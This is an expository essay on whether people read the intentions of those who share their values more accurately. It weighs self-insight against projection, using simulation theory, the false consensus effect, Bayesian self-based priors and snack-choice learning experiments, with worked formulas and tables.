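# Do people read the intentions of those who share their values better, and is that understanding or projection?

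## What it means to read another's intentions correctly

People constantly judge what others want, what they are trying to do and what they will do next, though they can't observe another person's wants or aims directly. Psychologists call this ability mentalizing. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) defines it as attributing mental states such as knowledge, intentions and emotions to oneself and others. People seem to do this better with those who are like them. *Knowing me, knowing you* (Barnby, Raihani and Dayan, 2022) reported that similarity between two people improves their predictions of each other and makes them less likely to suspect harmful intent. It is less clear whether the improvement amounts to understanding.

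Suppose Marta turns down a promotion. Her colleague Tom, who has wanted that job for years, thinks she is holding out for a better offer. Another colleague, Ines, would have refused the job to protect her own free time, and she thinks Marta did the same. Marta later confirms that Ines is right. Ines may have guessed correctly because she had noticed things about Marta, such as the overtime she never takes and her choir on Thursdays, or because she asked herself why *she* would refuse and gave that answer. We can't tell which from one correct guess. It would help to know what Ines would have said if Marta had refused because her father was ill. Ines would probably have given a different reason if she was attending to Marta, but would have said "free time" again if she was describing herself.

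Ines and Tom are the *observers*, the people who judge what someone else wants, intends or will do. Marta is the *target*, the person they judge.

### Preferences, values and intentions

A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that shows in choices, such as one snack over another or a free Thursday over overtime pay. A *value* is a broad, stable preference about what matters, including how much weight a person gives to other people. Marta's ranking of time over money is a value if it also governs which flat she rents and whether she works in August. An *intention* is the outcome a person is acting to bring about. This excludes side effects, even foreseen ones. Marta knows that her refusal keeps the post open for Tom, but that isn't her aim. It also excludes things she likes but is doing nothing to get, such as a bigger office.

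In everyday reasoning people move freely between intentions, patterns of behaviour and values. Roth and Marsella (2026), in *Theory of mind on demand*, asked 40 people in the United Kingdom to give examples of the beliefs, goals, intentions, habits, preferences and opinions of six targets, including their mother, their best friend and bus drivers in general, and to explain each answer. One participant thought that their mother intended to be a good wife, "because she is and this is important to her". The participant inferred the intention from how the mother usually behaves and what she values. The mother wasn't asked whether this was right, so the answer is evidence of how people reason but not of whether they reason correctly.

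Inferring someone's intention from their values is often reasonable, but it can go wrong because a single action can serve many intentions. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2017), in *Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference*, give the example of a hand closing on a bottle. The person may be thirsty, clearing the table, refilling a guest's glass, or taking the bottle away from a drunk guest. Marta's refusal is at least as ambiguous.

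When an action doesn't make the intention behind it clear, observers have to rely on something else. Chambon and colleagues showed people short films of an actor's movements, stopped the films earlier or later, and made one intention more frequent than the others so that viewers came to expect it. Viewers relied on that expectation more when they had seen less of the movement, and when the intention was abstract or social rather than a simple motor goal. If this carries over to offices, people should rely heavily on their expectations when they explain a refused promotion. But the researchers created the expectations in the experiments by controlling how often each intention appeared, so the experiments don't show whether an observer's own preferences play the same part.

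### Three different tasks

Researchers use quite different tasks to study whether people "read minds". Quesque and colleagues, a panel of 43 co-authors, complain that the field uses one term for several constructs and several terms for one, which makes findings hard to compare or generalise. They recommend specifying which mental state people are mentalizing about, such as beliefs, intentions or desires. Answering the present question requires distinguishing between the tasks of predicting a choice, estimating a preference and naming an intention.

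Predicting a choice means saying what the target will do, or did. In *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), participants learned which snack another person had picked from each of 20 pairs. An observer can predict well without knowing the target's reasons. Someone who knows that Marta has refused three promotions, for example, can predict that she will refuse a fourth. *Deciding to simulate*, a study of how people predict others' risky decisions, points out that people's answers may also depend on whether they are asked to choose on someone's behalf, predict what that person would choose, or predict what that person should choose.

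Estimating a preference means ranking or weighting outcomes as the target would, for example judging how much Marta cares about time compared with pay. *NegotiationToM* (2024), a set of test questions for language models, includes questions about preferences. Two campers bargain over food, water and firewood, and the model has to pick the item that one of them wants most. Other questions are about the purpose of a remark, such as whether a camper is making small talk to build rapport or arguing from personal need. Separating the two is useful because a reader could get either one right and miss the other. A camper who asks for firewood to keep a dog warm wants firewood, and is also making the remark for a purpose, perhaps to win sympathy.

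Naming an intention means saying what a person was trying to bring about with this act on this occasion. Ines may know that Marta values her free time and still misread her refusal, if Marta refused this time because her father was ill.

Most of the evidence on similarity concerns choices and preferences, because a prediction about something like a snack choice can be checked against a known answer. Predicting an act correctly is only weak evidence of having understood the intention behind it, since different intentions can lead to the same act. And if Chambon and colleagues are right, observers rely more on prior expectations when judging abstract intentions than in simple tasks, so the size of an effect found with snack choices may be a poor guide to its size with motives.

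Many studies of intention use the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other takes what is left. In *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, players rated the dictator separately for self-interest and for intent to harm, since a greedy split is compatible with both. In *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, recipients who were more prone to paranoid thoughts gave higher ratings of harmful intent. This finding is good evidence about the recipients, but it doesn't show that the more suspicious ones were wrong, because the division of the money does not reveal what the dictator intended.

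The two halves of the result that Barnby and colleagues reported should be judged differently. Predictions can be more or less accurate, but people can attribute less harmful intent to a similar partner without reading that partner more accurately. If the partner did mean harm, they are reading the partner less accurately.

### What counts as the right answer

To score an observer, a researcher needs some independent record of the truth about the target. There are three common kinds.

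The most straightforward standard is the target's own choices. Tarantola and colleagues first measured participants' own tastes, through bids and choices, and then scored their predictions of another person's choices against what that person had picked. Those choices are hard to dispute as a record of behaviour, but people's tastes overlap. Nine in ten participants bid more for a Twix bar than for Polo Fruits sweets, and across all the pairs the average agreement was 69.8%. An observer who ignored the target and always named the more popular snack would therefore match about seven people in ten, so a score of 70% on such a task may reflect only knowledge of which snacks are popular, rather than insight into the target.

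The natural standard for intentions is the target's own report, such as the explanation Marta gives over lunch. Her explanation bears directly on her reason, which no record of her choices does. But she may give her colleagues a presentable reason, and she may not know the real one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, cite a long-standing worry in psychology that what people report about their minds can diverge from the process that produced their behaviour. The standard may also unfairly favour observers who are similar to the target. If "I wanted my evenings back" is the explanation that people like Ines and Marta tend to give, they will agree on it whether or not it's true, and the researcher will record their agreement as accuracy.

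An experimenter can avoid both problems by assigning the preferences. Li and colleagues had language models negotiate over five issues and gave each side a private table of points that summed to 100, with a different value for each issue. The researchers therefore knew each side's top priority and could check whether an observer had identified it. This setup is artificial, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that real negotiators have unequal information, alternatives that change while they talk, and relationships that outlast the deal. With human observers, it might also remove the advantage that researchers want to study. If Ines has that advantage because she knows from experience how caring about one's evenings affects one's decisions, a table of points handed out ten minutes earlier may not reproduce it.

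An exact record also doesn't show whether Ines understood Marta. When an observer's own points match the target's, the observer can get full marks by copying them out. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report accuracy separately for pairs with aligned preferences and pairs with opposed ones.

### Actual and assumed similarity

The reason for that advice is easy to see with three numbers. Let $s$ be the importance that Ines gives to free time on a scale from 0 to 10, $t$ the importance that Marta gives to it, and $j$ Ines's judgement of Marta. *Actual similarity* is the closeness of $s$ and $t$, each measured separately. *Assumed similarity* is the closeness of $j$ and $s$, that is, of Ines's judgement of Marta to her own preference. (*Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* has a measure of this kind, the gap between the attitudes that participants reported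 for themselves and the ones they ascribed to someone else.) Accuracy is the closeness of $j$ and $t$. The three gaps constrain one another:

$$|j-t| \le |j-s| + |s-t|$$

An observer who assumes that another person is similar to her will guess closely when they are similar, whether or not she understands that person. If Ines is at 9 and Marta is at 8, Ines's guess of 9 for Marta is off by 1. If Marta is at 3, the same guess is off by 6. Only targets who differ from the observer can show whether she moves away from her own answer when she should.

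Feeling similar to someone is different from being similar to them, but much research relies on the feeling because ratings are easy to collect. In *Partner similarity and social cognitive traits predict social interaction success among strangers*, felt similarity strongly predicted how well people thought an interaction had gone, while similarity in measured brain responses did not. Brain responses are not preferences, so this is little evidence about preferences in particular, but it is a reason not to treat a rating of similarity as a measurement of actual similarity.

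People can also be similar in different ways. *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children’s Social Preference Inferences?* points out that two people may move alike, like the same things or belong to the same group, and that these similarities need not have the same effects. Roth and Marsella's participants tended to assume that a person who resembled them in one way also resembled them in others. Ines and Marta agree about evenings, but they might agree about little else.

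Outside the laboratory, people who are alike tend to end up knowing each other. In *Neural similarity predicts whether strangers become friends*, people whose brains responded alike to film clips before they met were closer in their friendship network eight months later. A researcher who compares friends with strangers is therefore likely to be varying both similarity and familiarity, and familiarity may help by itself. The 24 participants in *Predicting Intentions of a Familiar Significant Other Beyond the Mirror Neuron System* inferred their partner's intentions correctly 91.15% of the time and a stranger's 88.60% of the time. Years of watching a partner could produce that small gap even if the two people were not alike.

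Liking is harder to separate from similarity. Similar people tend to attract one another, as *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination* recounts, so a charitable reading of a similar person may come more from affection than from inference. Liking may also affect how much similarity people assume. Tan, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in the dark*, found signs that how far people assume a stranger shares their own aversive traits depends on how much the stranger attracts them. Shared group membership is a further complication. In *Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking*, participants attributed more harmful intent to partners from the political out-group. Party affiliation gives information about preferences but also evokes hostility, so a researcher who varies only party cannot tell which of them raised the ratings.

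Sened, Phan and Thornton (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of similarity, familiarity, and liking on social inference strategies*, tried to separate these effects in four studies with 1,136 participants. People who were more familiar with a target relied more on what they knew about that person. Those who felt more similar to the target, or liked the target more, relied more on what they knew about themselves. This suggests that Ines, who feels that she and Marta are alike, is likely to draw on self-knowledge when she reads Marta's intentions, but it doesn't show whether doing so gave her any insight.

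Three explanations could account for why Ines was right and Tom was wrong, and more than one may be true. First, self-insight may have helped Ines. She knows how a love of free time leads a person to turn things down, so she could recognise the same pattern in Marta. Simulation theory, on which people predict others by running their own decision process, is one version of this idea. Second, Ines may have projected her own preference onto Marta without any evidence from Marta, who happened to share it. Third, people's own preferences may interfere with their judgement. On this explanation, Tom's ambition biased him even though the evidence about Marta was available to him, and Ines did better only because nothing biased her.

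## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Ines could have worked out why Marta turned the job down in two ways. She could have imagined being Marta and getting the offer, and noticed what she felt inclined to do. Or she could have applied general knowledge about people, such as that those who want their evenings free avoid jobs with long hours. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which method people mostly use. The argument matters here because an observer's own preferences affect the first method much more than the second.

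### Simulation and theory

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed the modern version of simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became one of its main defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with Frank, who is standing outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside. His decision-making mechanism takes in this desire and belief and produces a decision to go in. An observer who isn't thirsty can pretend to have the same desire and belief, run them through her own decision-making mechanism, and get a pretend decision to go in. She then attributes that decision to Frank. Simulation theorists describe her mechanism as running "off-line" because her pretend decision doesn't send her into the café.

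Under the encyclopedia's working definition, a simulated state must resemble the state it simulates and must come from re-using the same kind of mechanism. Someone who works out what Lisa sees from a detailed knowledge of vision meets the first condition but not the second. Similarly, Ines could have arrived at "free time" by reasoning from general knowledge, and her answer would have sounded the same as one produced by simulation.

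On the rival view, which philosophers call the theory-theory, observers rely on tacit laws about how minds work. One law is that if a person wants an outcome and believes that some action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, the person will decide to do it. Supporters disagree about where the laws come from. Some think that children work them out by testing hypotheses, much as scientists do, and others think that the core is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, as in the theory-theory, or build a model and run it, as in simulation theory, except that the observer doesn't have to build a model because her own mind serves as one.

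Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a form of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why imagining being another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people need a theory to simulate a bridge because they are so unlike one, but that another person is similar enough for them to use their own minds as a model.

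This reply makes simulation depend on similar decision-making mechanisms, not similar preferences. Frank's thirst is only an input, and an observer who isn't thirsty can pretend to be. So simulation theory alone gives Ines no advantage over Tom, as long as Tom knows what Marta wants and can pretend to want it too. That could fail in three ways.

First, Tom may not know what Marta wants. Simulation theorists hold that people who notice no relevant difference between themselves and another person make no adjustment and attribute their own states to that person. Gordon distinguishes between imagining oneself in another person's situation and imagining being that person in the situation, as an actor becomes a character. If Tom imagines himself, a man who has wanted the job for years, receiving Marta's offer, he has done only the first. This is projection, and it would have worked well if Marta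 had been ambitious.

Second, Tom may know what Marta wants but fail to keep his own wishes out of the simulation. In Goldman's account, an observer runs the simulation, looks inward to recognise the kind of state it has produced, and then judges that the other person is in that state. Throughout, she has to quarantine her own preferences, which takes effort. If they affect the simulation, she will correctly recognise the state it produces but attribute the wrong state to the other person. Goldman therefore expects people to make egocentric errors. Such an error counts as interference when the observer has evidence that should have corrected her.

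Third, the mechanisms themselves may differ a little. Tom can pretend to want free evenings, but he may not know how that wish weighs against the fear of disappointing a manager. Ines has lived with that conflict. If self-insight gives similar observers a real advantage, it seems most likely to come from knowing how a preference leads to an action, beyond knowing what the preference is.

Many theorists now think that people both simulate and theorise. Heal, for example, would restrict simulation to processes that make rational sense, such as deciding to phone a sushi restaurant because you want sushi. Predicting how a drug will affect someone's mood requires information about the drug. So evidence that people use general knowledge doesn't rule out that they also use self-insight, or vice versa.

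A colour-preference experiment shows how difficult it is to distinguish the processes on the basis of behaviour alone. Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, asked 24 students in Salzburg which of two colours they preferred, which a typical student of their own sex would prefer, and which a typical retiree of the opposite sex would prefer. The students' predictions matched their own choices more often for the student than for the retiree, and the difference was larger when the colours were two shades of the same colour, such as green. The researchers had expected people to simulate in that case, because they have few concepts for telling such shades apart and so little basis for applying a theory. The result is consistent with simulation, but the students may also have known something about students' tastes. There was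 also no actual student or retiree to check the predictions against, so the experiment measured assumed similarity rather than accuracy.

### How people misread minds

Philosophers have mostly tried to explain why mindreading succeeds, but Spaulding's *Mind Misreading* examines when it fails. She distinguishes people who are trying hard to be accurate from people who want a quick answer. The second group tends to project their own mental states onto people who seem like them and to apply stereotypes to people who don't. Tom's mistake may therefore have come from a stereotype about how colleagues bargain rather than from his own ambition.

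Spaulding's account also explains why similarity isn't enough to make projection accurate. People can overestimate how alike they are, or start from their own view and adjust too little for differences. They can also be right about the similarity but wrong about themselves. Her example is a man who believes he has no racial prejudice but has a good deal of it. When he meets another man with the same attitudes, he correctly judges that they are alike but wrongly concludes that the other man believes in racial equality.

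People who are trying to be accurate make other mistakes. They may be too tired to look beyond superficial cues, apply a model that doesn't fit the situation, or let self-interest bias their search for evidence. Spaulding argues that people with little self-awareness are less likely to notice these mistakes. Her review of known errors leads her to hypothesize that, other things being equal, self-aware people read others more accurately. She also points out that self-awareness depends heavily on executive function, roughly the ability to control attention and hold back a response. A correlation between self-awareness and accuracy would therefore be hard to interpret, because good attention might produce both.

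### Working back from an action to a goal

Simulation and theory are accounts of where an observer's knowledge of minds comes from. A third group of researchers has tried to formalize the inference itself. In their account, called inverse planning, the observer assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals and infers which goals would make the observed action sensible.

Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, apply this to people who pick a snack from a shared supply and leave the rest for someone else. In their model, the value of an action $a$ to the person choosing is

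$$U(a) = \alpha R_{\text{self}}(a) + \beta\, \mathrm{E}[R_{\text{other}}(a)]$$

where the two $R$ terms are the rewards to the chooser and to the other person, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights that the chooser gives them. The second reward is an expected value because the chooser may not know what the other person likes. The model makes the chooser more likely to take an action the higher its value, though not certain to. An observer who sees the action then works backwards with Bayes's rule:

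$$P(\alpha, \beta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \alpha, \beta)\, P(\alpha, \beta)$$

Suppose one cupcake and one doughnut are left in the office kitchen. Marta and Tom both prefer cupcakes, and Marta knows this. She picks first and takes the doughnut. For simplicity, suppose an observer considers only two possibilities, that Marta cares solely about her own snack or solely about Tom's. Suppose also that people take the option they value more 88% of the time. A self-interested Marta would then take the doughnut 12% of the time, and a generous Marta 88% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should now be 88% sure that she was being generous.

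The last term in Bayes's rule is the observer's belief before seeing the action, which can depend on the observer's own preferences. A selfish observer who thinks that other people are probably selfish too might start with a 10% chance that Marta is generous. After seeing her take the doughnut, he should raise it to 45%. A generous observer who starts at 90% should end at 99%. Both reasoned in the same way about the same act, but the selfish observer still suspects a selfish motive, while the generous one hardly considers it. If Marta does the same thing again the next day, the selfish observer should rise to 86%, and most of the disagreement disappears. Inverse planning is therefore compatible with the idea that people start from themselves, because it describes how they should revise their starting beliefs.

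Inverse planning models usually give every observer the same starting belief. In *Action understanding with presentational goals*, by Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg, the model observer begins with a uniform prior over how much a character called Red likes or dislikes another called Green, how much Red cares what an onlooker thinks, and what Red wants the onlooker to think. The researchers showed 100 people 16 short stories about characters choosing fruit. The model's estimates of Red's feelings about Green correlated at 0.88 with the participants' estimates. Its estimates of how much Red cared about the onlooker's opinion correlated at only 0.52 until the researchers added an unplanned rule of thumb, in which some people simply check whether Red behaved differently when watched. A statistical model that used only surface features of the stories predicted average judgements about as well as the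 inverse planning model on stories it hadn't been fitted to, but the inverse planning model predicted the spread of answers better.

Davis and colleagues' result was clearer, because models that left out what the chooser knew about the other person's tastes couldn't account for people's judgements. Both studies make it plausible that people infer goals from actions. But a model with one prior for everybody can't explain why Ines and Tom disagree. To explain that, it would need to give them different priors.

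### The false consensus effect

People expect others to share their choices. *The “False Consensus Effect”*, a 1977 paper by Ross, Greene and House, reported four studies in which people judged their own responses to be relatively common, and the opposite responses to be more revealing of the person who made them. In the best-known study, Stanford students considered whether to walk around campus wearing a large sign. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, both those who agreed and those who refused thought a clear majority would choose as they did. The two groups can't both have been right, and for years psychologists treated the effect as irrational.

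In 1989 Robyn Dawes argued that it need not be. Suppose a student has no idea what share $p$ of students would wear the sign, so that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She then finds that she would wear it herself. Her own choice is a sample of one, and it was more likely to come out as it did if $p$ is high. By Bayes's rule the density of $p$ is now $2p$, and the share she should expect is

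$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p \, dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should expect a share of 1/3. Both have reasoned correctly from the one fact each has, but their estimates differ by 33 percentage points. More generally, someone who knows that $k$ out of $n$ people agree should expect a share of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If Ines knew nothing about a stranger, she should therefore think the stranger twice as likely to share her choice as to make the opposite one.

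Correct reasoning can still produce a wrong estimate. If 70% of students would wear the sign, a student who agrees to wear it and guesses 67% is off by 3 percentage points, while one who refuses and guesses 33% is off by 37. This fits SPSP's observation that false consensus effects are much more pronounced among people in the minority.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, accepted that some projection is justified and looked for a part that isn't. They had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and then estimate the percentage of adults who would agree with each. The correlation between each student's own answers and the errors in that student's estimates averaged 0.16, which means that students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they agreed with themselves. Warning some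 students about the bias did not reduce it, and neither did showing some the true percentage after every estimate.

A weakness of that experiment is that the students were estimating the views of adults in general, while most of the people they knew were presumably other students. In a second experiment, 61% of the students agreed with one statement about being hurt by criticism, against 47% of the national sample. Some of the excess may therefore have come from students generalising from their friends instead of from themselves.

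A third experiment tested Dawes's argument more directly. Krueger and Clement asked 222 students to estimate what percentage of Stanford students had agreed to wear the sign, and then told them about one, three and finally twenty students who had supposedly all agreed. At first, the estimates of students who would have agreed and those who would have refused were about 20 points apart, less than the 33 that Dawes's argument allows. After hearing about all twenty, the first group should by the formula expect 22/23, or about 96%, and the second 21/23, or about 91%, a gap of about 4 points. The two groups were still 15 points apart. Some participants may not have believed that twenty people in a row agreed to such an odd request, which would partly explain why the gap stayed so large.

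In a version without people, 97 other students guessed the percentage of blue chips in an urn. The first blue chip should have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%, just as one's own choice should, but three quarters of them stayed at 50%. So people infer far more from their own choice than from a single chip, which they almost ignore. This means the size of the false consensus effect may look right by Dawes's standard without people having reasoned as he describes.

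Projection helped the students in the first experiment a little. Their estimates correlated with the true percentages at just 0.07, and this fell to 0.01 when the researchers controlled for the students' own answers, so nearly all of their slight accuracy came from projecting. Students with more typical views should have projected more, since their own answers were a better guide to everyone else's. But the correlation between typicality and projection was 0.003, which suggests that students didn't know when their own answers were a good guide.

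False consensus can also involve less projection of preferences than it appears to. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects for questions that leave more room for interpretation. Someone who says she likes parties may be picturing dinner with friends, while someone who says he doesn't may be picturing a nightclub. Both could be right about how many people like the kind of party they pictured. Tom may likewise have pictured a different job from the one Marta refused.

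### One's own preference as a starting guess

Dawes's argument concerns populations, but Ines was judging one person about whom she had some evidence. The same idea carries over if her own preference is a starting guess that she revises. Call this a self-based prior. As before, $s$ and $t$ are the importance that Ines and Marta give to free time, and $j$ is Ines's judgement of Marta. Before she has any evidence, Ines guesses that Marta is at $s$, with a variance of $\tau^2$ for how far other people tend to be from her. Each thing she sees Marta do gives a noisy reading of $t$, with variance $\sigma^2$. If $n$ such readings have a mean of $\bar{x}$, and both distributions are normal, her best estimate is

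$$j = w s + (1-w)\bar{x}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The weight $w$ on her own preference is large when the evidence is scarce or noisy, and shrinks as she gets more evidence. People might reach a similar compromise without calculating anything, by anchoring on their own answer and adjusting it. In Tarantola and colleagues' model of how people learn a stranger's snack choices, people's own tastes also influence what they learn.

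How well this works depends on the distance between them, $d = |s - t|$. The error $j - t$ equals $w(s-t) + (1-w)(\bar{x}-t)$. Squaring it and averaging over the noise in the readings gives

$$\text{expected squared error} = w^2 d^2 + (1-w)^2 \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is the error an observer makes by starting from her own preference when the other person's is different. The second is the error from the noise that remains in the evidence. If she ignored her own preference and used only the evidence, her error would be $\sigma^2/n$.

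Take $\sigma^2 = 4$, $n = 4$ and $\tau^2 = 1$. Then $w$ is 0.5. If Ines and Marta have identical preferences, Ines's expected squared error is 0.25, against 1 without the prior. If they are 3 points apart on the scale, it is 2.5. Starting from herself pays as long as $d$ is below $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, and costs her accuracy beyond that. With 16 readings instead of 4, much less depends on whether they are alike:

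| Readings of the target | Weight on own preference | Error at $d=0$ | Error at $d=3$ | Error without the prior | Prior pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 | $d \approx 1.73$ |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.25 | $d = 1.5$ |

The gap between a similar and a dissimilar observer falls from 2.25 to 0.36. An observer with a self-based prior therefore shows the pattern that researchers report. She reads people like her more accurately than the evidence alone would allow, and people unlike her less accurately, without any special understanding of similar people. She isn't being irrational if $\tau^2$ is a fair estimate of how much others differ from her. If the average squared distance is 1, her error with four readings averages 0.5 across targets, half of what it would be without the prior.

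The other explanations correspond to different assumptions about the same quantities. Under pure projection, $w$ stays at 1, so the error is $d^2$ however much evidence there is. Under interference, $w$ doesn't fall as much as it should as evidence accumulates. If $w$ stayed at 0.5, the error at $d = 3$ would still be 2.31 after 16 readings, compared with 0.52 for an observer who revised properly. After only 4 readings the two observers would be indistinguishable, so an experiment that measures people once can't separate interference from a sensible prior.

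Self-insight lowers $\sigma^2$. If Ines knows from experience how someone acts when protecting her evenings, she learns more than Tom does from each thing Marta does. Suppose her readings have a variance of 1 and his have a variance of 4, and neither uses a prior. Her error is then a quarter of his after 4 readings and still a quarter of his after 16, although both errors are small by then.

### Popular tastes and predictable people

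Similar observers can also be more accurate even when their own preferences don't affect their predictions, because people who share a taste mostly share the popular one. Suppose that 70% of people prefer snack A to snack B, and that everyone knows this and predicts A for every target. If observers and targets are paired at random, the two have the same taste in 58% of pairs (49% both prefer A and 9% both prefer B), and the observer is right in 49/58 of these, or 84%. In the other 42% of pairs their tastes differ, and the observer is right half the time. A researcher who compared the two kinds of pair would find accuracy 34 points higher in the similar pairs, though no observer projected their own taste or understood the target as an individual.

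Comparing observers who judge the same targets solves this problem. In this example, observers who prefer A and observers who prefer B are equally accurate about targets who prefer A, so the advantage disappears. Knowledge of the population probably matters more for snacks than for the statements in Krueger and Clement's first experiment, where students showed almost no accuracy once their own answers were set aside.

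Some targets are also more consistent than others. Two people could have identical preferences, yet one might pick the snack she prefers 95% of the time and the other only 60%. An observer who shares those preferences and always acts on them will match the first on 95% of trials and the second on 60%. If the researcher measures similarity by counting matching choices, the first target will look much more similar to the observer, and she will also be much easier for any observer to predict. Schurz and colleagues faced a related problem because their participants answered less consistently for the retiree than for themselves, which could by itself have lowered the match. They therefore repeated their analysis using only the colour pairs on which people had been consistent both for themselves and for the other person.

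### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful experiment would give different observers the same target and the same evidence, and vary only the observers' own preferences. Population knowledge and consistency couldn't then explain differences in accuracy between observers, because neither depends on the observer's preferences. An experimenter can do this by assigning the preferences, though that may understate the role of self-insight. Researchers who can't assign preferences can instead use a regression that estimates accuracy and bias separately, as researchers who study couples do.

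Comparing other observers with neutral ones, who have no preference, would show whether similarity helps or dissimilarity harms. On the interference account, dissimilarity should mostly harm accuracy. Similarity may also help a little, because a pull towards one's own preference is a pull towards the right answer when the target shares it. Neutral observers are hard to find, though, because even someone who rates free time at 5 out of 10 has a preference and will be closer to some targets than to others.

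When a task involves no other person, such as learning which snack a machine will dispense next, people have no reason to draw on what they know about themselves. If they still do better when the machine's pattern matches their own tastes, their preferences are affecting how they learn or respond in general.

When the target is similar to the observer, differences in self-knowledge do little to distinguish understanding from projection. Good self-knowledge should help an observer who understands others through self-insight, but as Spaulding's prejudiced man shows, it also helps one who merely projects. The two explanations make different predictions about dissimilar targets, because projecting one's own preference more accurately doesn't help there.

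| Explanation | Only the observer's preferences change | Evidence about the target accumulates | Comparison with a neutral observer | The task isn't social | Observers differ in self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-insight | Accuracy rises as the observer gets closer to the target | Similar observers stay ahead until everyone is nearly right | Similar observers do better, dissimilar ones about the same | No advantage | More helps, mainly with similar targets |
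| Pure projection | Judgements move all the way with the observer | No change | Similar observers do better, dissimilar ones worse | No effect, if people project only onto minds | More helps with similar targets only |
| Interference | Judgements move part of the way with the observer | Errors about dissimilar targets persist | Dissimilar observers do worse, similar ones about the same or slightly better | Effect remains | More helps with dissimilar targets, if people can correct for a bias they know about |
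| Self-based prior | Judgements move with the observer, most when evidence is thin | Effect fades | Similar observers do better and dissimilar ones worse, mostly early on | No effect, unless people treat their tastes as a clue to the pattern | More helps with similar targets, mostly early on |
| Population knowledge | No change | Evidence replaces general knowledge equally for all observers | No difference | No effect, unless the pattern follows popular tastes | No effect |
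| More consistent targets | No change | Consistent targets are easier to learn for everyone | No difference | Any consistent source is easier to learn | No effect |

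## Experiments on learning what another person chooses

The effect of a self-based prior should fade as evidence accumulates, while interference should persist. Tarantola and colleagues could distinguish the two because they gave people far more evidence about a stranger than the task required.

### Learning a stranger's taste in snacks

The 31 participants arrived hungry after three hours without food. They bid up to £3 for each of 40 snacks. They knew they might have to buy one of the snacks at a random price if their bid was at least that high, so their best strategy was to bid what each snack was worth to them. They then chose one snack from each of 20 pairs.

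Next, the researchers gave each participant a partner, chosen at random from 11 people who had made similar choices in a pilot study. The participant had to learn which snack the partner had picked from each pair. Every pair came up 30 times, which made 600 trials. After each answer, a yellow box marked one of the two snacks, and participants knew that it would mark the partner's real choice 80% of the time. Each correct answer earned them a penny.

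This feedback is noisy, but it adds up quickly. Each time the box marks a snack, the odds that the partner chose it rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Suppose Ines loves Twix bars and begins 70% sure that her partner chose the Twix, when the partner actually chose the Polo Fruits. After ten showings the box will typically have marked the Polo Fruits eight times and the Twix twice. The odds in favour of the Polo Fruits are then

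$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 4^{8-2} \approx 1755$$

to 1. Someone who began 70% sure of the Polo Fruits would be at more than 9,500 to 1, but the difference no longer matters. Both should give the right answer practically every time.

The participants didn't manage this, and made more errors on pairs where their taste differed from their partner's. The gap was widest early on but remained in the last ten showings of each pair, when their scores had stopped improving. Tarantola and colleagues measured agreement by how much more a participant had bid for the right snack than for the wrong one. This difference predicted accuracy in the first, middle and last ten showings, with coefficients between 0.42 and 0.56. These are on a log-odds scale, so a similar coefficient meant fewer extra errors as accuracy rose. Participants were also quicker to give answers that matched their own taste.

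### A starting guess and a pull on the choice

To find out where people's tastes had their effect, the researchers combined a model of learning across trials with the drift diffusion model, which describes the decision within each trial. It represents a decision as a point that moves between two boundaries, one for each snack. The point drifts towards the snack that the evidence favours, but random noise also moves it, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. Stronger evidence makes the point drift faster, which produces quicker answers and fewer mistakes.

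A participant's taste could enter this process through her belief before any feedback. In the model, the probability that she initially gives to the right snack is

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more she bid for the right snack than for the wrong one, and $\beta$ is how strongly her taste affects her belief. If $\beta$ is 0, she starts at 50%. She then updates by Bayes's rule, as Ines did above, and her belief determines how fast the point drifts. Her taste therefore matters less with each showing. This is the self-based prior.

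Her taste could also affect where the point starts. If it starts closer to the snack she likes, she needs less evidence to choose that snack. This bias does not fade, because the point goes back to the same place at the start of every trial, whatever she has learned. In a standard diffusion process the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1-e^{-2vhz}}{1-e^{-2vh}}$$

where $v$ is the drift rate, $h$ is the distance between the boundaries, and $z$ is how far along that distance towards the right answer the point starts. The values that the researchers used in their simulations imply a drift rate of 1.53 for someone who is certain of the answer, and a distance of 2.10. If she starts in the middle, she will be right 96.1% of the time. Suppose her taste moves the start by a twentieth of the distance. She will then be right 97.2% of the time when she shares her partner's taste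 and 94.6% when she doesn't. She knows the answer equally well in both cases, but she makes nearly twice as many mistakes about the partner who differs from her.

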